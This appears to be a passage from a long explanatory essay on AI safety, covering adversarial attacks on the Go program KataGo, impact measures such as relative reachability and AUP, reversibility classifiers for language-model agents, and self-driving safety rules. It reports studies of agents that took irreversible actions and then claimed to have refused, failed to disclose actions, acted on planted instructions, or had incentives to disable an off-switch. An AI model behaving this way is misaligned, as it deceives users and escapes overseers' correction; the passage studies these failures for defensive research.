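Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

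In ordinary play, the human gets the head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 that July with a two-stone head start. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The retrained networks learned to beat the original attacker, but further training made the attacker dangerous again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

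- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more ring positions for longer.
- They ran nine rounds of training in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design that builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

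The table shows how often ring attackers won after further training against each defence. The first two results come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023 network) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
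| Practice on further ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders used different amounts of search. Search makes a large difference. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but 27% at 65,536 visits.

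The attackers in the nine-round experiment all used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues write that these differences are subtle to a human and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. A defender that had learned to handle one kind of ring still lost to another.

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the cause is a lack of examples. Rings seldom come up when the program plays itself, and there are a vast number of kinds to learn. He suspects that any one attacker finds only one or two of the many gaps.

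Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In certain positions KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from capturing one in return. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Wu found that the network's predictions in such positions were the same whichever version of the rule was in force. His best guess was that the network had not learned to take account of a rule that almost never affects the result. A system that flags dangerous commands could fail in the same way. If the server's name made no difference in nearly all its training examples, the system might ignore the name in the one case where the name showed that the data was live.

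KataGo's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, according to its training site, which describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site's updates for 2025 and 2026 do not mention ring attacks, and it remains unclear whether the new networks can withstand them. The switch alone is not very reassuring, given how poorly the earlier vision transformer did. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), did better than a similar-sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

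### Competence without human concepts

Zhu's third claim is that an AI doing a narrow task either does not need to generalise like a human or can easily learn to. The second alternative looks wrong for Go. People can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack, but neither thousands of practice games nor a new network design gave the programs a reliable defence.

KataGo's mistakes did no harm, so they don't rule out the first alternative. When it lost a ring of stones, it only lost the game, and the researchers gave Wu the game records to use in training. The mistakes were harmless because so little was at stake, but a narrow task can have high stakes. A program that sets the dose of a single drug has a narrower task than KataGo, yet a similar blind spot could kill a patient. Wang and colleagues make the same point about automated trading and self-driving cars.

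It is less clear that KataGo lacks the human concept of a ring. Tseng and colleagues say that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. But when Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without, they found strong differences in a few parts of one layer. So the network responds to rings in some way, even though it mispredicts what will happen to them.

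*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tests more directly what a network represents. It examines "ladders", in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. The researchers froze a trained network and trained only a small added part to predict whether the group would escape. The added part could succeed only if the network already contained the relevant information. It did significantly better on networks that included transformer layers, which suggests that a network's design affects which patterns it learns to represent.

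The Go results give Zhu's larger argument good evidence that excellent performance on familiar cases can hide gross failure on unfamiliar ones, but weaker evidence that an AI needs human representations. Whether a player can capture a ring depends on the rules of Go and the position on the board, not on anyone's values, so Christiano's reply to step 4 applies fully here.

KataGo also failed against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. It had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives need not be human-like as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it encounters. The same standard can be applied to its ability to recognise danger. KataGo met that standard reasonably well until someone began choosing inputs to make it fail. An agent that reads emails and web pages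 written by strangers is similarly exposed, so a low error rate in everyday use is weak evidence of how it would handle an attack.

### Four questions for sorting tasks

Zhu's two questions are difficult to answer directly, since few developers can measure how well a system has learned someone's representations. Four more practical questions do much of the same work:

1. *Breadth.* How many kinds of harm could the system do, and could an engineer list them without knowing much about what the principal values?
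2. *Reversibility.* If the system makes its worst plausible mistake, will the principal notice in time and be able to restore what was lost?
3. *Novelty.* Will the system face situations unlike those in its training, including ones that somebody has designed to mislead it?
4. *Autonomy.* Can the system act before a person has looked at what it is about to do?

A system needs human-like judgement of its own when the possible harms are broad and lasting, some of the situations are new, and nobody checks its actions first. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, there is an easier way to make the system safe. If the principal can undo its mistakes, they are tolerable. If an engineer can list the harms, developers can write a check for each. If the situations are familiar, a classifier trained on past cases may be good enough, and if a person reviews every serious action, that person can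 supply the judgement. The Go program KataGo handles unfamiliar positions badly, but it doesn't need human-like judgement, because it can do only one kind of harm and the players can start another game.

**An edit under version control.** Version control software keeps every earlier state of a project's files. If an agent breaks the program, the developer can go back to the last version that worked, as in Zhu's web app. The agent may therefore misunderstand what the developer wants and still be safe to use, but only while it is editing files. If the agent runs the edited program and it emails every customer, restoring the old file will not recall the emails. If the agent puts a password in a file the public can see, someone may copy it before the developer notices. So the developer should ask the four questions again whenever the agent moves from changing files to using them.

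An engineer can list most of the possible harms of a change to a live database without any special insight into the owner: the change could destroy data, corrupt it or expose it to strangers. Whether the owner can recover depends on having backups that the agent can't reach, which PocketOS did not have. Even good backups do not make up for the hours in which customers had no service. Most commands are routine, but an agent may come across a storage volume it has never seen before, so the owner should not rely on what it has learned from past cases. The simplest remedy is to have a person confirm any command that deletes or overwrites live data. With that rule and separate backups, the agent needs accurate facts about the servers far more than human-like judgement.

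Some database changes are harder to classify. Suppose an agent merges customer records that look like duplicates, but two of them belong to a father and son with the same name and address. The command may not look destructive, and the owner may not discover the mistake until long after the last clean backup. To avoid this mistake, the agent needs to know something about how people live or ask before merging.

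**Running a company.** An AI that runs a company on its own gets bad answers to all four questions. It could do harm in more ways than anyone can list, and many of them depend on what the founder cares about. It could reverse a price rise but not always win back the staff or customers it had driven away. Markets change, and competitors would look for its weaknesses. This job needs human-like judgement. The founder can either supply that judgement by reviewing the AI's decisions or give the AI only narrower jobs, such as sending invoices and scheduling deliveries.

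Reviewing only the big decisions would catch part of the danger. Christiano pointed out that an AI can notice that a binding agreement is a big deal without being able to tell which agreements are good. An AI could therefore bring a ten-year contract to the founder just because it is long. But the decline Zhu saw at Microsoft was an overall trend, which need not involve any single decision that someone would have flagged. High-impact calibration could miss a trend like that completely because it judges one action at a time. The founder would have to review the company's direction as well as the actions the AI flags.

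## Flagging actions by irreversibility and side effects

Christiano's rule was that an AI should consult its principal about actions that are irreversible or use a lot of resources. If he is right that this mostly suffices, a system can recognise many high-impact actions while knowing almost nothing about people, because an action's resource use and reversibility are largely facts about the world.

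### Christiano's hard cases

Christiano listed seven decisions that a well-meaning AI might get wrong. He said that the rule would cover all of them except possibly acausal trade, a bargain between agents that cannot communicate, where each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. The table shows how the rule applies to each case.

| The AI's mistake | Would the rule flag it? |
|---|---|
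| It makes a binding agreement that its principals later regret | Yes, because the agreement limits all its later choices |
| It gives in to a credible threat to blow up the world | Yes, if the demand is large or the concession is permanent |
| It accepts a risk of extinction that its principals would think too high | Yes, because extinction is permanent |
| It runs simulations in which the simulated minds suffer | Only if they use a lot of computing power |
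| It avoids all agreements with competitors and falls behind | Probably not, because no single action does the harm |
| It develops too slowly and loses half the value it could have secured | Probably not, for the same reason |
| It misses a chance for acausal trade that disappears once it becomes too powerful | Only if it treats becoming more powerful as a step to ask about |

Giving in to the threat could cause the principals a large loss, and refusing could end the world. Under the rule, the AI should ask before doing either, and it can do this without knowing which is right.

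The simulations are harder to flag this way. A simulation can end without having changed anything in the outside world, and the computer is then free for other work. The suffering cannot be undone, but the AI would count it as a loss only if it already believed that simulated minds can suffer. The AI would flag a very large simulation for its heavy use of computing resources, and the principal might then approve it as a large calculation.

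Christiano described the missed acausal trade as more of a "slow-burning problem" than a catastrophe. But two other cases on his list also involve harm from something the AI fails to do, which a rule that examines proposed actions can't catch. The rule would also miss such failures by more ordinary agents. An agent that manages a company's website could let the domain name expire, and a stranger could buy it, without the agent ever proposing an irreversible action.

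The rule also needs a threshold, because every action uses some resources and permanently changes something, even if only a log entry. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while doing its task, have tried to replace the simple rule with a numerical measure.

### Measuring lost options

Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no reason to protect anything else. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase by taking the shortest path. They want it to go around the vase, but they also want an agent that makes omelettes to break eggs, so they cannot simply forbid irreversible actions.

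Their solution is an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world or what can be achieved in it. The agent's total reward becomes

task reward − β × d(*s*; *s*′)

Here *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, and *s*′ is a *baseline* state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *s*′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small reward for saving time, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is less than the large reward for making the omelette.

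To define *d*, Krakovna and colleagues first define how reachable one state is from another. If the agent needs N steps to get from *x* to *y* by the shortest route, the reachability R(*x*; *y*) is γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1. (If chance plays a part, R is the average of γᴺ under the best policy.) Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, falls as *y* gets further away, and is 0 if the agent can never get there.

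One could then define the penalty as 1 − R(*s*; *s*′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does one irreversible thing, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over all possible states *x*:

d(*s*; *s*′) = average over *x* of max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

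The formula adds up the options the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Breaking a second vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty rises.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. The agent does not pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could do if it tried. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the value it could attain on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

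Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve by waiting. The weight λ roughly reflects how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward omits something important. Turner and colleagues hoped that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals would usually also stay able to pursue the one its designers wanted, even if nobody had written that goal down.

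AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it can cover the resource half of Christiano's rule. An agent that acquires a lot of money or computing power becomes better able to pursue most goals, and the formula counts this as impact. Turner and colleagues penalised gains for a different reason. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, disabling the switch would preserve its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. AUP discourages this by penalising any change in ability compared with doing nothing.

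### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a floor has two rows of three squares. A robot stands at the top left, a vase is in the top middle, and a door is at the top right. The bottom row is empty. The robot can reach the door in two moves by going straight and breaking the vase, or in four moves by going around it.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals. Each is worth 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of further moves the robot would need to achieve it. A goal that has become impossible is worth 0. The table gives the goals' values after each possible first step.

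| Auxiliary goal | Robot waits | Robot moves right and breaks the vase | Robot moves down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the bottom-left square | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Reach the bottom-right square | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stand directly below the unbroken vase | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |

The scale is the total for waiting, 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.98 = 2.94. Moving right changes the three values by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which add up to 1.00. Dividing by the scale gives a penalty of 0.34. Moving down changes each value by 0.01, for a penalty of about 0.01. Every later move on either route also adds about 0.01, so the total penalty is about 0.35 for the short route and 0.04 for the long one.

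Suppose reaching the door adds 1 to the score and each move subtracts 0.05. The short route then scores 0.90 − 0.35λ, and the long route scores 0.80 − 0.04λ. The robot breaks the vase when there is no penalty, and still does at λ = 0.1, where the short route scores about 0.87 and the long route about 0.80. It goes around the vase when λ is above about 0.32. At λ = 1, for example, the short route scores 0.55 and the long route 0.76. Once λ passes 20, both routes score below zero and the robot stays where it is.

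Relative reachability gives a similar result. The room has eleven possible arrangements: six with a broken vase, one for each square the robot might occupy, and five with an unbroken vase, since the robot cannot stand on it. Breaking the vase makes those five unreachable. With γ set to 1, which ignores distance, the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Moving down has no penalty because the robot can move back up.

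In both calculations the robot avoids the vase without knowing that anyone likes it. But under AUP this depends on the third auxiliary goal. Without that goal, the short route has a total penalty of 0.02 and the long route 0.04, so no value of λ would make the robot go around the vase.

### Choosing the baseline

A penalty with a poor baseline can make an agent do harm it would not have done without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds like the one above to show this.

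In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square and can do so without touching the sushi. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In the second, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent *never acted*, a rescued vase counts as a deviation because it would have broken by now, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

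The *stepwise* baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent does not have to prevent what other people do, and it is penalized only once for a rescue, so it gains nothing by reversing it. This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage, so the agent is not penalized. The correction is to compare two predicted futures over the next several steps, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

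Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on these two worlds and on a third, in which the shortest path pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. Relative reachability and AUP both performed well on all three worlds when used with the stepwise baseline. The simpler measure, which scores how hard it is to return to the baseline, failed on the box world with every baseline. Agents with no penalty did well on the sushi and vase worlds, so the penalties caused the failures there.

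These results are less encouraging than they look, because the researchers chose the β for each penalty that did best on a hidden score expressing the designer's true preferences. The results show that a good weight exists in these worlds, but a designer who had that score would not need an impact measure.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out a case that the stepwise baseline gets wrong. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car looks harmless compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to specify the sensible default for each task.

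### Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet that was not its concern. They used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random values to the world's states, and set λ at 0.67.

The full version of AUP, which had a perfect model of each world and looked up to nine steps ahead, achieved the best outcome in all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. A model-free version of AUP, which learned from experience, failed only the off-switch test, because it compared outcomes just one step ahead. An early form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescued-vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and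 its focus on losses, and expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both.

Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. This suggests that in such a small world, losing the ability to move a crate interferes with most goals anyone might have.

However, gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test and called avoiding side effects a "large and unsolved problem". The test is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. The agent moves across the grid, creating or removing cells for reward. Its side effects are the damage it does to patterns of green cells, which does not affect its reward.

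Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, could not use the same random goals in SafeLife because they would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. Instead, they had an agent wander at random, trained a small network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. They then compared an agent trained with the AUP penalty to one trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

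| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a quiet world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agent had no information about the green cells' importance, so this is evidence that an impact measure can work without a human model. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green cells better in the three static tasks, but the agent usually earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

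AUP did better because it penalizes changes less when the agent can reverse them. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from each of two states to the other within *k* steps, their attainable values differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. At the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this bound is about 2 for a change that takes two steps to reverse, compared with a largest possible difference of about 33.

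Some results remain unexplained. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. Most tests used the same randomly generated worlds the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving. The penalty also did not prevent serious mistakes during training.

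### Irreversibility in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can send emails, edit files and make purchases, and listing every state it might reach is impractical. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from evaluators such as smaller language models. Other recent work is closer to Christiano's rule and checks whether the agent could undo each action.

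*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of software tools into five classes, from R0, for actions that only read information, to R4, for actions that nobody can undo. An action counts as exactly reversible (R1) only if the previous state was recorded in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 covers actions whose effects the agent can make up for closely enough to satisfy the principal. Any action the classifier does not recognise goes into R4.

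Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools with help from an AI system. Most only read information, but they put 115 of the other 203 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI help, and gave only 75 the same class as before. He rated 67 as harder to reverse and six as easier. Because Sufi was reviewing his own work and an AI proposed most of the ratings, these figures do not measure accuracy, but they suggest that reversibility is less obvious than Christiano's rule implies. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change and who could repair it.

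The researchers also applied several rules to recordings of an agent at work, to see when each would have required approval. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack.

| Rule | Harmful actions flagged | Requests for approval in runs without an attack |
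|---|---|---|
| Ask only about actions of high severity | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Ask by reversibility class, and treat possible leaks of data as irreversible | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule's perfect score depends on treating a web page fetch as a possible way for private data to leave. All 11 of the additional actions involved fetching a page, and when the researchers treated that as ordinary reading, the rule caught 18.

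The agent took 8,761 actions, so the 1,904 requests would have interrupted the principal on about 22% of them. Some of those interruptions may have been worthwhile, because a run without an attack can still include an important purchase. Even so, the rule interrupts often for one whose appeal is that it needs little judgement. The recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cannot show how users would have responded.

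Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made further changes of the kind a colleague might make, and then restored the agent's saved copy, which erased the later changes. In another, removing a database table that the agent had added also deleted a row that someone had put there later, even though the database looked exactly as it had at the start. The starting-state baseline had a similar problem in the sushi world, where returning to the start meant undoing what other people had done.

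*POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo each proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none. The gate improved the average results of four of the six agents tested on airline bookings. It relies on a map of how actions affect one another, which people have to prepare for each new set of tools.

Getting the agent itself to act on such labels is also difficult. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models in a simulated office where every tool had a declared effect. Before this training, one model had deleted items or sent messages without confirmation 94 times in a single set of tests. Training greatly improved its work, but the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to tools it had not seen. The models had attached the habit to the tools' names, and adding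 the effects to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. This is the failure to generalise that Zhu feared, and it occurred with a category much simpler than human values. A classifier outside the model, such as Waghmare and Sufi's, avoids this failure for tools that someone has labelled.

Recognising a problem does not guarantee that an agent stops in time. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Agents may also be less careful when an action can be undone. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), researchers gave agents tools that returned incomplete results. Agents acted more often when a reversible action was available, and they disclosed little. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they did so. Being able to reverse an action is of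 little use to users who do not know there is something to undo.

### Which changes matter

An impact measure treats a change as large when it affects many options, but the principal may care about something else. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but usually harmless. Wei Dai imagines an AI that steals money by hacking a bank. The bank could in principle get its money back, and a small theft would use few resources and close off few options, but a user who thinks theft is wrong would still want the AI to ask first.

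Krakovna and colleagues accept that people value some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state its own weight in the formula and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with the temporary file, but weights learned this way are a human model.

Under Christiano's wide safety margin, the temporary file would lead only to a needless question, but interruptions at a rate of 22% would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The margin does not help with the theft, because the rule gives the AI no reason to ask. A fixed ban on entering other people's systems would handle that case better than a measure of irreversibility.

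### Small acts with large effects

Some catastrophes begin with a small physical act, such as sending a message. A measure based on how many things an action moves or alters would assign almost no penalty to a false report of a missile attack. Relative reachability and AUP can avoid this mistake because they measure what remains possible afterwards. If the report started a war, many goals would become unattainable and the penalty would be very large.

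But the agent must predict the war to calculate the penalty, which means predicting how the people who read the report will behave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from it. In SafeLife, the agent could learn the consequences of its actions from the rules of the game, but the consequences of a message depend on how its readers respond.

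Researchers who work on language-model agents avoid this problem by treating all communication as irreversible, regardless of content. Kovalenko and Redchych put sending an email in the same class as deleting data, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. They classify actions "by consequence, not by mechanism". Waghmare and Sufi similarly place any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. The agent then doesn't need to predict how readers will react, but it also treats a harmless thank-you note the same way as a message that could cause serious harm.

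Other small acts are dangerous only in particular circumstances. In a test from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's records contained what looked like a duplicate booking. The second booking was for a dependant, and it was the last appointment before an enrolment deadline. Cancelling an appointment is normally easy to reverse, but here it would cause her application to be withdrawn. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the records and held off in all ten runs. When its memory contained a note from an unrelated chore saying that the user did not want to confirm destructive actions, it cancelled the appointment in all ten runs without checking.

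A fixed label on the cancelling tool would probably have missed this danger. The agent found it by reading two records and a date, which supports Christiano's view that many serious mistakes can be recognised from ordinary facts. In the other ten runs, the agent was equally able to understand the records but missed the danger because it did not check them.

### Whether the auxiliary goals bring human concepts back

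The best evidence that impact measures don't need human concepts is that random goals worked in the gridworlds. But a person had already decided what the objects in those worlds were. The program represented a crate as a crate, and goals could depend on little besides such objects. A random goal defined over the pixels in a photograph of a kitchen would probably have nothing to do with whether the vase on the table was intact.

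SafeLife provides a partial test of this, because Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary goal that was a random combination of the pixels in a blurred image of the game. On the task where new cells appeared at random, this goal did about as well as the learned goal on reward and cut side effects by 48%. On the other tasks it reduced side effects only slightly or not at all. The learned goal usually did better, so some structure seems to help. The learned goal got its structure from the agent's observations of the game, without human judgements, which counts against Zhu's claim that the representations have to be the principal's. But the game contained only a few kinds of object, and damage to green patterns probably disrupted many of the regularities that a network would learn.

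For more realistic settings, Turner and colleagues suggested training an agent on tasks such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, and using those tasks as the auxiliary goals. The agent would then be careful about anything that affected those tasks, without anyone having to list the possible side effects. It would have no such reason to protect something unrelated to them, like the vase in the worked example when the third goal is left out. By choosing the tasks, the designer tells the agent what people care about. This requires far less than a full model of human values, but the designer's knowledge still determines what the agent protects.

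Kumar and Garrabrant raise a more practical doubt in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). The essay encourages research on safety methods that do not model people, and it includes impact measures among them. But they observe that impact measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and that such agents are likely to need human models anyway to do their jobs. If an agent already predicts how people will react to its emails, leaving those predictions out of its safety check would have little benefit and could make the check worse at recognising a dangerous message.

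## Rules fixed in advance

A system does not have to judge danger itself if people decide beforehand which conditions are dangerous. It only has to detect whether one of those conditions holds. For example, lift designers know that people can be seriously injured if a lift moves with its doors open, so they install a switch that stops it from moving unless the doors are closed. The switch prevents injuries even though nothing in the lift's controls represents an injury.

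A rule like this can fail because it does not cover the way the harm happens, or because the system does not detect that the rule's condition is met. Self-driving cars have failed in both ways. They are a good test of the approach because driving already has detailed written rules, and public agencies investigate when something goes wrong.

### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of mathematical rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a car that would never cause a crash. They did not promise that it would never be in one, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

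They started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable is vague and changes over time, so they replaced it with five common-sense rules they could state precisely:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even if it is yours.
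4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For the first rule, they worked out how much room a car needs behind another car travelling the same way. In the worst case they allow for, the front car brakes hard while the rear car speeds up until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

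or zero if the result is negative. The values in this table are round numbers for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (about 45 mph) |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Most the rear car may accelerate in that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least the rear car will brake afterwards | 5 m/s² |
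| B | Most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, which is 10 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s, and the third term is the 44.1 metres it needs to stop. The last term is the 25 metres the front car travels while stopping. The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, it would be about 60 metres.

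When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and a car that responds at that moment still has room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes using a theorem prover, which is software for verifying proofs, to check the rules for cars in a single line.

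The formula has no term for what people think or want, but choosing its numbers takes human judgement. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the rear car may hit it. A higher value of *B* would prevent that, but the rear car would have to keep a longer gap. If *B* were infinite, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap would grow to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally then. Choosing *B* involves the same trade-off as the one between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and they want regulators to settle it.

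*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A car using RSS needs only the numbers to respect that line, and doesn't have to model why people drew it there.

### What has gone wrong on real roads

The proof covers a car's decisions, so errors in what the car perceives need separate treatment. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her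 as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, which made it worse at predicting where she was going.

The car failed partly because its software lacked the knowledge, which every driver has, that people cross roads where they are not supposed to. But a rule about moving objects would have been enough to avoid Herzberg, without a better concept of pedestrians. If the software had kept the record of her movement whenever her label changed, it could have used her speed and direction to predict that something solid was about to enter the car's path.

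Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that anyone could prove a self-driving car safe by driving it. They assumed that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and wanted these cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing that they met this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving at 30 miles per hour, and the testing would have to start again after every software change.

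Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, made a less ambitious comparison in 2025. They reported that its driverless cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. The researchers work for the company, but the difference is large. Like Christiano's performance guarantee, though, the figure is an average, and it could be good even if every car in the fleet makes the same mistake in some rare situation.

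School buses turned out to be such a situation. Texas has a simple rule that drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and must stay stopped. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had not stayed stopped. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the cars had stopped for a bus, or begun to, and then moved off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

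Waymo had also programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

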